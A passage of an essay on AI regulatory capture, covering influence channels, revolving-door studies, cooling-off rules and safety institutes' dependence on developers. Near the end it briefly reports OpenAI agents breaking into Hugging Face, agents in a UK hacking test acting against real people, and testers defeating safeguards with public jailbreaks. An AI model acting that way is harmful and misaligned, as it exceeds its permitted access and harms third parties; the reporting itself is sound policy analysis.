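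A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their view. Other interviewees mentioned advisory board seats, endowed professorships and payments that free academics from teaching. Academics who study large models may also need a company's computing power, which favours research useful to the company.

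Funders also influence which problems experts study. In June 2026, Anthropic promised $200 million to help workers displaced by AI, starting with research into displacement. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who wanted governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. Even if the company's research is excellent, a government that relies on it will know most about the questions Anthropic chose to study.

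### What policy experts noticed

Wei and colleagues' 17 expert interviews from early 2024 are the best evidence on how common such influence is in US AI policy. The table shows the channels the experts named most often.

| Channel of influence | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting safety and innovation as opposites |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
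| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important channel of influence, though this was before the AI super PACs existed. Some worried that companies' voluntary safety policies had become the starting point for regulation. The former staffer also said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more facts than anyone else.

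Most of the experts saw no capture yet. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

These numbers show how many experts thought a channel mattered, not how much it changed policy. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which were most relevant, so they may have named some they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. The sample was not random, and it left out current employees of companies that develop general-purpose models, who might have defended their employers but would also have known more about what those companies were doing.

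The experts disagreed about the media, and two who had worked in Congress said that some outlets were very hostile to technology companies. One analysis of *The New York Times*'s AI coverage found that it quoted technology companies 67% of the time and civil society groups 6%. But November's votes against data centres suggest that being quoted often has not made the industry popular.

### Counting capture in the news

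In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to measure the AI industry's influence from news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, retaliation against critics and exaggerated claims about technology. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found. They counted 249 instances, and 11 articles contained none. The most common argument against regulation, found in 16 articles, was that it stifles innovation.

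Those 249 instances include conduct that may not have captured any policy. A company that breaks copyright law or overstates what its product can do adds to the total even if no rule changes, and lobbying counts even if it achieves nothing. By this method, every report of companies lobbying for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would count as evidence of capture, although the moratorium failed.

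The count also depends heavily on the choice of articles. The researchers took 25 from those they had collected while discussing regulatory capture, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage of the periods around three AI summits and the EU AI Act negotiations. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, because Reuters reports what is newsworthy, and a successful private meeting may never be reported.

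The two readers also had difficulty agreeing on what counted. Before they discussed their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in another 35. They later settled these disagreements, but another team could easily have reached a different total.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether any of these mechanisms affected regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which their data alone can't justify. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

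The paper is also a small piece of evidence against the strongest fears about academic capture. The FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing accepted it even though it names technology companies as major sponsors of the conference. Sponsorship doesn't silence every critic, though it may still affect what most researchers choose to study.

### Who gives regulators evidence

US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider written public comments before making it final. Legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical information.

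In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They left out duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

Businesses sent more of these comments than any other group but supported them with less evidence. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university comment. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, so some companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

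Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That conclusion is reasonable if information capture means overwhelming an agency with references. But a developer's main advantage is its knowledge of its own models. It can describe unpublished tests without citing anything, and counting citations would miss this. The researchers also excluded reports that commenters attached to their submissions.

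The quality of the evidence is harder to judge, because nobody checked whether the cited sources were right or supported the claims. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and no type of commenter relied on them significantly more than another. Preprints are normal in AI research, where waiting for peer review could mean giving an agency outdated evidence. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 39% when universities cited theirs. This is a reason for some caution about company research, but the comparison rests on only 117 business citations.

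Organisations outside industry also relied heavily on their own work. Of the 38 organisations that made 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. An agency that trusts a comment because it has many footnotes could therefore be misled as easily by a campaign group as by a company.

The study doesn't measure the comments' effect, because many of the proposals have not yet led to a rule. Research on other subjects gives mixed results. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often discuss comments mainly to protect a rule from legal challenge.

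### The accusation against Anthropic

Warnings about AI can also be a form of influence. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks thinks Anthropic is frightening governments into passing strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would be entry-barrier capture.

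Dario Amodei replied to this kind of criticism in August 2026, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and help smaller competitors, often by exempting companies with low revenue or small training budgets (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The revenue thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic supported, support his claim.

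The exemptions only partly answer Sacks's objection, because a growing company will eventually cross the threshold and have to build a compliance system that Anthropic already has. However, these laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which should be affordable for a company with $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's own legislative proposals were also relatively light, and a company that wanted to exclude competitors would probably have asked for more. The proposals give more reason to suspect capture that weakens regulation than capture that shuts out competitors.

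Anthropic's warnings may also hurt its business. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI and so contributing to opposition to data centres. Anthropic needs data centres too, so if Baker is right, using fear to win favourable rules would also do the company considerable harm. Amodei doubts that warnings are the main cause of the public's distrust. The warnings could also help Anthropic commercially, by suggesting that its models are powerful and that it is more careful than its competitors.

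Sacks has interests too, since venture capitalists make money from start-ups, which lighter rules may help. But we can't judge whether AI is dangerous from his interests or Anthropic's. If the warnings are correct, rules based on them could serve the public even if Anthropic also profits.

Fear could lead to capture even if every warning is sincere. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that public anxiety has increased demands for AI regulation, and argues that capture is more likely when technology changes quickly and companies know more than regulators. Legislators who feel they must act quickly will rely on whoever can explain the technology, often a developer. This is a good reason to give officials other sources of expertise, though those sources would need funding.

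### Philanthropists who pay for expertise

Much of the money for independent AI expertise has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They fund Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving was the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technology specialists and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, government departments and think tanks.

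In 2023, *Politico* reported that three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy working on AI or a closely related issue (summarised in Fortune, 2023). It said that a fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, also had one. Blumenthal had recently helped to unveil a plan for licensing AI, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on long-term risks instead of more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies.

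The critics of 2023 feared that safety money would protect companies from regulation, while Sacks complains that it produces too much of it. Both could be partly right if Congress passed strict rules about future catastrophes and neglected present harms, but so far it has passed no binding law on frontier AI safety. The fellows may have influenced the debate, but they haven't produced the outcome either side feared.

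It is also unclear whether the fellows influenced the senators' priorities or the senators wanted fellows because AI was already a priority. Either would explain why the fellows worked in the offices most active on AI.

The best defence of the fellowships is that Congress needs the help. Without philanthropic money, it would have to find public money, manage with less help, or accept more from companies. Wei and colleagues cite another *Politico* report that Google and Microsoft had also funded congressional staff. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, says that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. That makes the fellowships look less like a route into AI companies, but it also means that a funder's choice of fellows can affect policy long after the fellowships end.

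These arrangements were fairly open. Horizon publishes a list of its fellows, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy named its first funder when the institute was a year old. Some government appointments were harder to trace. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used Freedom of Information Act records to report on staff hired by Jason Matheny, a White House adviser in 2021 and 2022. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and they later supported policies that Anthropic also supported. These ties raise a reasonable conflict-of-interest concern, but they don't show that Anthropic influenced Matheny or the staff. The company was about a year old when Matheny left the White House, and people who share a funder often agreed before they received any money.

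### What the safety donors stand to gain

Moskovitz has a financial interest in AI as well as a philanthropic one. Longterm Wiki, a weak source, says he invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds and estimates his stake at 0.8% to 2.5%. At Anthropic's offer price, even 0.8% would be worth about $12 billion. The same page says he and Tuna moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, which would still leave them with most of it. Open Philanthropy also has personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him.

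Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic gives him a reason to want rules that help the company, which may not be strict ones. A rule that raised every frontier developer's costs would probably lower the value of his shares, unless it hurt competitors much more. His financial interest is therefore a poor explanation for any support he gives to strict rules on all developers, but a good reason to look carefully at any proposal that would favour Anthropic.

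Critics often make the network sound more unified than their evidence shows. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the partisan group Bull Moose Project, describes "captive think tanks" and counts $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient. But Coefficient is also a major funder of global health and animal welfare, so its total giving is weak evidence of its influence on AI. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Shared donors are a reason to ask how independent those warnings are, but don't show that Anthropic directs them.

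Still, safety donors have considerable resources. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reports that Coefficient is considering a $1 billion AI programme. That is more than 30 times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spend on federal lobbying in a year, though much of it could go to technical research and it could be spread over several years.

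Safety research may become less independent as Anthropic's founders and employees start giving away their shares. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation will be the two main vehicles for the new philanthropy. If a new safety rule reduced Anthropic's share price by 10%, the company's $70 billion public benefit fund would lose $7 billion, some of which might have paid for safety research. Researchers hoping for grants would therefore have a reason to avoid recommending such a rule, even if no donor mentioned it.

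## Staff who move between government and AI companies

Some people who test AI models for governments used to work for AI companies, and some officials later take jobs with those companies. Political scientists call this the revolving door. The usual fear is that officials go easy on companies they hope to join, but the prospect of a job could also encourage officials to be strict. Researchers have found evidence of both effects in other industries.

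### Why a future job could make an official lenient or strict

An official who wants to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it. Economists call this the rent-seeking or "quid pro quo" view, although it doesn't require an explicit deal.

The opposite view is that the prospect of a private-sector job can encourage tougher enforcement. If a law firm needs someone who can win difficult cases, a government lawyer can attract its attention by winning them against its clients. Officials may also favour complicated rules, because companies will later pay for help in understanding them. In AI, that could contribute to entry-barrier capture, since a large developer can afford such help more easily than a start-up.

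To test whether the prospect of a job at an AI company makes officials lenient, researchers can check whether the same official treats a future employer differently from other companies, in cases the official didn't choose. This is better than comparing officials who leave with those who stay, which can't settle the question because the leavers may simply be more able. An official might still favour a company out of admiration and join it for the same reason, but admiration would not so easily explain leniency that increases when companies are hiring.

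### Patent examiners

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) came close to this ideal test in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, which studied just over a million US patent applications from 2001 to 2015. The patent office sends each application to a specialist unit, which assigns it to an examiner more or less at random. Many examiners later join the law firms that file applications for inventors, so the researchers could compare how an examiner had treated a future employer with how they had treated other firms.

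Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. Later patents cited these patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, cautions that grant rates alone can't show that examiners were hoping for jobs, since a firm might, for instance, hire an examiner after a good experience with them. But Tabakovic and Wollmann found that the extra leniency averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms that never hired them but were in the same postal area as their future employer. They favoured firms near their old universities too, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

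This is strong evidence that job prospects affected decisions. It doesn't show that anyone made a deal, and Tabakovic and Wollmann think tacit understandings or social norms could produce the same pattern. The examiners who left also weren't bad at their jobs in general. The patents they granted to other firms received about 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, so a rule keeping such people out of the patent office might make its work worse.

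### Securities lawyers and bank regulators

The results were quite different at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's earlier SEC cases and a roughly 7% higher chance that the lawyer had charged the company's chief executive.

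Lawyers based in Washington, and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, were exceptions and had weaker results on some measures. The study covers only cases that the SEC chose to file, so it would miss a lawyer who pleased a future employer by dropping an investigation. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before cases reached litigation.

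Supervision may explain part of the difference between the agencies. A junior patent examiner makes thousands of small decisions that a busy supervisor barely checks, so leniency is easy to hide. An SEC trial lawyer works in public against the kind of firm that might later hire them, and the firm can see how good they are. An AI tester could similarly build a reputation by finding dangerous flaws if the test reports are public, but only the developer knows how strict the tester was if they are secret.

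Evidence from banking is less direct. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online career histories of current and former bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. But strict enforcement also gives banks a reason to hire anyone who understands the rules, including regulators who had been lenient, so this tells us little about individual behaviour. Lucca and colleagues call the evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent".

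Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that when financial firms hired former regulators as executives, their share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day of the announcement. Investors might have expected either special favours or better management. Over the next quarter, firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5% and the firms' debt fell relative to their assets, which is consistent with better management. Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines in the two years before or after the hire, though they could see only public enforcement. They concluded that any exchange of favours was "not flagrant".

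### What a former official's contacts are worth

Former officials also sell access to the people they used to work with. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measured the value of that access by following former Senate staff who had become lobbyists. When the senator they had worked for left office, their revenue fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. Clients must have been paying partly for the connection, since the lobbyists had not become less skilled. Lobbyists who had worked for members of the most powerful committees lost a substantial amount, while those connected to members outside these committees had no detectable loss.

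AI companies may hire former officials for their expertise, contacts or both, and the value of contacts depends on who is in power. A company that wants lasting access has reason to hire from both parties, and AI companies have done so. According to 东方财富网's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump administration officials in roughly the first nine months of 2026, one of them to its board, and OpenAI hired at least three. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, keeps a list of former Biden officials in the industry (Beaty, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026).

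### Who has moved in AI

The table lists some prominent moves into and out of government. The US AI Safety Institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Person | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI researcher, then founder of a safety nonprofit | Head of AI safety at the US institute (2024) |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind researcher | Senior scientist at the UK institute |
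| Jade Leung | OpenAI governance researcher | Chief technology officer of the UK institute |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist | White House AI adviser (2025 to March 2026) |
| Michael Kratsios | Executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to developers | White House science adviser (2025) |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic researcher | Director of CAISI for less than a week (2026) |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US institute | Anthropic (2025) |
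| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser | OpenAI (2026) |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft (2025) |
| George Osborne | UK chancellor | OpenAI (2025) |
| Nick Clegg | UK deputy prime minister | Facebook, now Meta (2018) |

Osborne had been out of government for nine years when OpenAI hired him, so the company was probably not rewarding him for any decision on AI. Sunak's case is more awkward because he set up the UK institute as prime minister and then joined a company whose models it tests. The committee that advised former ministers on new jobs told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office, and he said he would give his pay to charity. Ball was the architect of President Trump's AI plan, and OpenAI hired him to lead a new policy team before its planned share listing (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's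 Shazeer*). He could be useful because he knows the subject, because he knows the officials, or both.

Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues that such hires help the industry get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. That is plausible, but a list of job moves can't establish it. Nobody has done a study of AI like Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of patents, which would require a record of how particular officials treated particular companies. Such a record is becoming less likely in the United States, where CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This also removes one way for a strict tester to build a reputation.

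Collin Burns's case shows that industry ties can also make an official vulnerable to political pressure. He lost the top job at CAISI in April 2026, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Trump administration (Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, citing *The Washington Post*). His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, resigned after three months (Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November. Past work for an AI company is a legitimate reason to examine an official's decisions closely, but a government can also use it to remove someone for political reasons.

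### Pay, and shares that officials still own

The patent examiners responded to a fairly modest pay gap. After two years, they typically earned about $75,000 to $104,000, while law firms would have paid them roughly $100,000 to $160,000. The gap in AI is far larger. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and the UK institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

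A job is also a cheap favour for a company to offer, because it gets useful work in return. A job therefore has a much higher k in the condition s ≥ kR than most gifts do. However, a good AI researcher can expect offers from several companies and may not need to please any particular one.

An official hired from an AI developer may still have a financial interest in its success. Suppose the official owns 20,000 Anthropic shares. At $85 each, roughly the price just after the company's public offering, they are worth $1.7 million. A safety finding that reduced the price by 10% would cost the official $170,000, nearly a year's pay.

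US law generally makes it a crime for federal officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, with an exemption for holdings of up to $15,000 in a publicly traded company. The government can waive the rule, and White House waivers let Sacks work on AI policy while keeping some of his technology investments. In November 2025, *The New York Times* counted 449 holdings he had in companies with ties to AI, although Sacks disputed its account.

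### Selling shares and staying out of decisions

The simplest way to deal with an official's shares is to make the official sell them. US officials who have to sell can often postpone the capital gains tax, so the sale itself needn't cost them much, but they can lose a lot by missing later growth. A researcher who sold Anthropic shares to enter government in early 2024, when investors valued the company at about $18 billion, would have missed most of its rise to more than $1 trillion. Shares in a private company such as OpenAI are also harder to sell, because the company can restrict who buys them.

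An official who sells their stake in a company may still hope to gain a new one by taking a job in the industry. To limit this conflict, US rules require recusal, which means staying out of decisions that involve a conflict of interest, once an official starts negotiating for a job (Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*). The patent evidence suggests that this is too late, because examiners were lenient towards nearby firms that never hired them. Presumably there was often no negotiation to trigger a recusal.

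Recusal is also difficult in an industry with five main American developers. An official who used to work at OpenAI could leave tests of its models to colleagues, but a harsh report on Anthropic would still help OpenAI, and a general testing standard would affect both companies. An official who stayed out of all these decisions would have little work left.

### What cooling-off periods do

A cooling-off period temporarily limits what former officials may do after leaving government. For one year, senior US officials may not contact their former agency on behalf of a new employer. They can still join that employer immediately and advise colleagues who do contact the agency. Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement, could give such "behind-the-scenes" advice after joining a large law firm (POGO's *Former SEC enforcer joins major law firm*).

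The one-year ban applies only above a salary threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) examined federal payroll records for 2004 to 2021 and found unusually large numbers of employees earning just under that threshold at 33 agencies. On average, 49% of the staff at those agencies seemed to respond to the rule, giving up about $6,400 each to stay below the threshold. Some apparently accepted fewer promotions. This suggests that many officials valued future private-sector jobs enough to give up pay for them.

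The researchers also studied what happened when the SEC lost its exemption from the ban, around the start of 2014. Lawyers above the threshold then had worse job options outside the agency. Their enforcement activity rose compared with that of unaffected lawyers, which suggests that the prospect of outside jobs had been making them lenient. This result and that of deHaan and colleagues could both be right, because the two studies measure different things. A lawyer might bring fewer cases to avoid making enemies, and still fight hard in the cases that go ahead.

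The ban seems to have little effect on recruitment. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model based on the payroll data to estimate that extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%. An earlier version of the study, described in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), put the reduction in leniency at about 2% and the loss of staff at 0.14%. The leniency estimate is sensitive to the method, but the estimated loss of staff is very small in both versions. One reason for the small effects is that officials can avoid the ban by keeping their salaries down. Congressional staff also kept their salaries below a similar threshold, and those who did were more likely to become lobbyists, according to Poliscidata, a site that summarises political science research.

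A salary threshold also works poorly for AI agencies. In 2021, before local supplements, the threshold was about $172,400, while the ordinary federal scale stopped at about $144,000. An AI scientist on that scale could therefore join a developer and contact former colleagues immediately, except about specific matters they had handled in government. A rule based on duties would work better because it could cover anyone who had tested a company's models or decided how to respond to the results, whatever their salary.

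A longer ban would be fairer if the government paid people while it lasted. Suppose an institute employs 100 technical staff at $200,000 each and 15 leave every year. Paying all 15 their salaries for a year would cost $3 million, or 15% of the institute's spending on technical salaries.

### Better pay and better careers

Higher pay makes leaving less attractive without restricting anyone. Doubling salaries at this hypothetical institute would cost $20 million a year. The higher salaries wouldn't match OpenAI's stock awards, but they might keep people who like public service and mainly want to afford a house in Washington or London.

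Banking regulators had trouble retaining staff before AI companies began competing for technical workers. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. They also found that the best-educated regulators left soonest. A career ladder that let scientists earn more without becoming managers could help, provided that promotion didn't trigger a new restriction on their later jobs. Kalmenovitz and colleagues think stronger internal governance might do more than changing how long such restrictions last. For an AI institute, that could mean having a second team repeat important tests, so that no single person looking for another job decides the result.

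### Why a total ban could backfire

Sheila Bair, who ran the US agency that insures bank deposits, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated, according to PBS. The ban would remove much of the incentive to please a future employer, but also make the job much less attractive. A one- or two-year ban has very little effect on recruitment, but the existing rule lets people join a company immediately and is easy to avoid, so this doesn't show how a lifetime ban would affect recruitment.

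In AI, a young researcher who spent two years at a safety institute might have to give up decades of much higher pay. Some very committed people would still apply. Other applicants would be people developers didn't want to hire, who might struggle to tell whether a developer's explanation of a failed test made sense. The institute would then depend more on the companies' experts, giving the industry another way to gain influence.

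Banning former company employees from entering government could do even more damage, because much of the knowledge of how to train and test the largest models exists only inside a few companies. The limited evidence doesn't suggest that such recruits are generally soft on industry. In a small sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. But those lawyers had mostly given up a salary, while a researcher who leaves an AI company may still own a fortune in its shares. Requiring new officials to sell those shares would address that conflict and still let governments hire people who know how the models work.

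## AI safety institutes and their dependence on developers

Even expert government testers need access to the frontier models they test. No British or US federal law requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so testers in both countries work with whatever the developer agrees to provide. The European Union has been able to demand access since August 2026, but it has few people to use it.

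### One evaluation, step by step

In autumn 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and later published a long report on the results. Few government evaluations are as well documented, but Anthropic could have withheld something at almost every stage.

The tests depended on agreements, which developers can decline to sign. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not reach agreements until May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements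 With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that by then CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

Anthropic then chose when to hand over the model and when to start selling it, which determined how long the testers had. The institutes acknowledged that more time might have produced more findings. Even a developer that provides a model only five days before launch can truthfully say that the government tested it first.

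Anthropic also controlled which version of the model the testers received. Developers add safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A tester who has only the safeguarded version may learn that it refuses to help design a weapon, but not whether it could help if the safeguards were removed. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which solves the problem in those cases. Developers can still withhold records of how they trained a model, or change the model between the test and the launch.

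The testers examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and then tried to defeat its safeguards. The US team succeeded in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. Anthropic saw the findings before it released the model on 22 October, but the public learned about the weak safeguards only when the institutes published their report on 19 November.

No official could delay the launch over this result, and Anthropic alone decided whether to strengthen the safeguards. Releasing the model was probably reasonable, because other companies' safeguards failed in similar ways and the models of 2024 were much less capable than today's. But the same procedure would have applied to a far more dangerous model.

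Publication has since become rarer in the United States. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In June, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI still announced an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released later that month. There may be an innocent explanation, because GLM-5.2 is an open model that anyone can test without the developer's consent or secrets. Even so, the US government comments publicly on a Chinese competitor's model while saying little about the American models that most Americans use.

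### Powers, money and staff

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no law of its own | Part of NIST, working through voluntary agreements | EU AI Act |
| Can it demand information or a model? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it restrict a model? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it impose fines? | No | No | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
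| Funding | About £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million (2024) | About €46.5 million at launch |
| Official purpose | Research on advanced AI and ways to reduce its risks | Industry's main contact in government for testing | Enforcing rules on general-purpose models and supporting European AI |

The British institute could get legal powers only through new legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the institute still relies on developers' goodwill. In October 2026 it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" (AISI, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*). That may be its sincere view, but it would have good reason to write this even if it privately wanted binding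 rules, because developers could respond to a call for regulation by withholding their next models from it.

All three bodies are tiny compared with the companies they test. The British institute's budget, about $90 million, is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in November and about half of what the AI industry gave to political groups before the midterms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent nearly twice as much on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 as the US body was allocated in 2024. These comparisons overstate the testers' disadvantage, because finding a flaw in a model costs far less than training one. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

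The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has by far the strongest powers. If a developer's documents are not enough, it can run its own evaluation of the model and order the developer to reduce a risk (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after these powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

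Demanding documents is useful only if somebody can understand them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. Dividing them equally among the five main American developers would assign about seven people to each and leave nobody for European or Chinese developers.

The fines may also be too small to deter a very profitable violation. In the earlier invented example, a developer gained $2 billion by hiding a failed safety test. Even if the developer was certain to be caught, a fine of 3% of its annual turnover would cancel that gain only if its turnover were at least $67 billion. With a 50% chance of being caught, its turnover would have to be twice as high. Removing a model from the European market would cost the developer much more, so that power is the stronger deterrent if the Commission is willing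 to use it.

The EU AI Office's willingness to use its powers is untested. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He wanted the office to use its powers more actively, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. The break-in happened in July, before the office could enforce the Act's duties on developers, so it was more an early warning than a failure of enforcement.

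### Late and missing access

For most of its existence, the British institute has had trouble getting access to models before their release. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most of the major developers had not given it this access, although they had supported pre-release testing at a summit the previous November. In 2025, Google told *Time* that it had shared its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with the institute only after releasing it. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking a safety pledge, while Google said it was honouring its commitments.

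In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told *Politico* that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying it was available only to some American organisations. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

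Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, and it probably had little choice. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer is reluctantly obeying such a request or welcoming an excuse to skip a test.

The administration reversed its position in October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)), 17 days after the request became public. The dispute probably did less practical harm than it appeared to, because the institute couldn't have run its most sensitive tests for part of that time anyway. In August it had disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and resumed most of its work around the start of October, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating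 dangerous capabilities* (2026).

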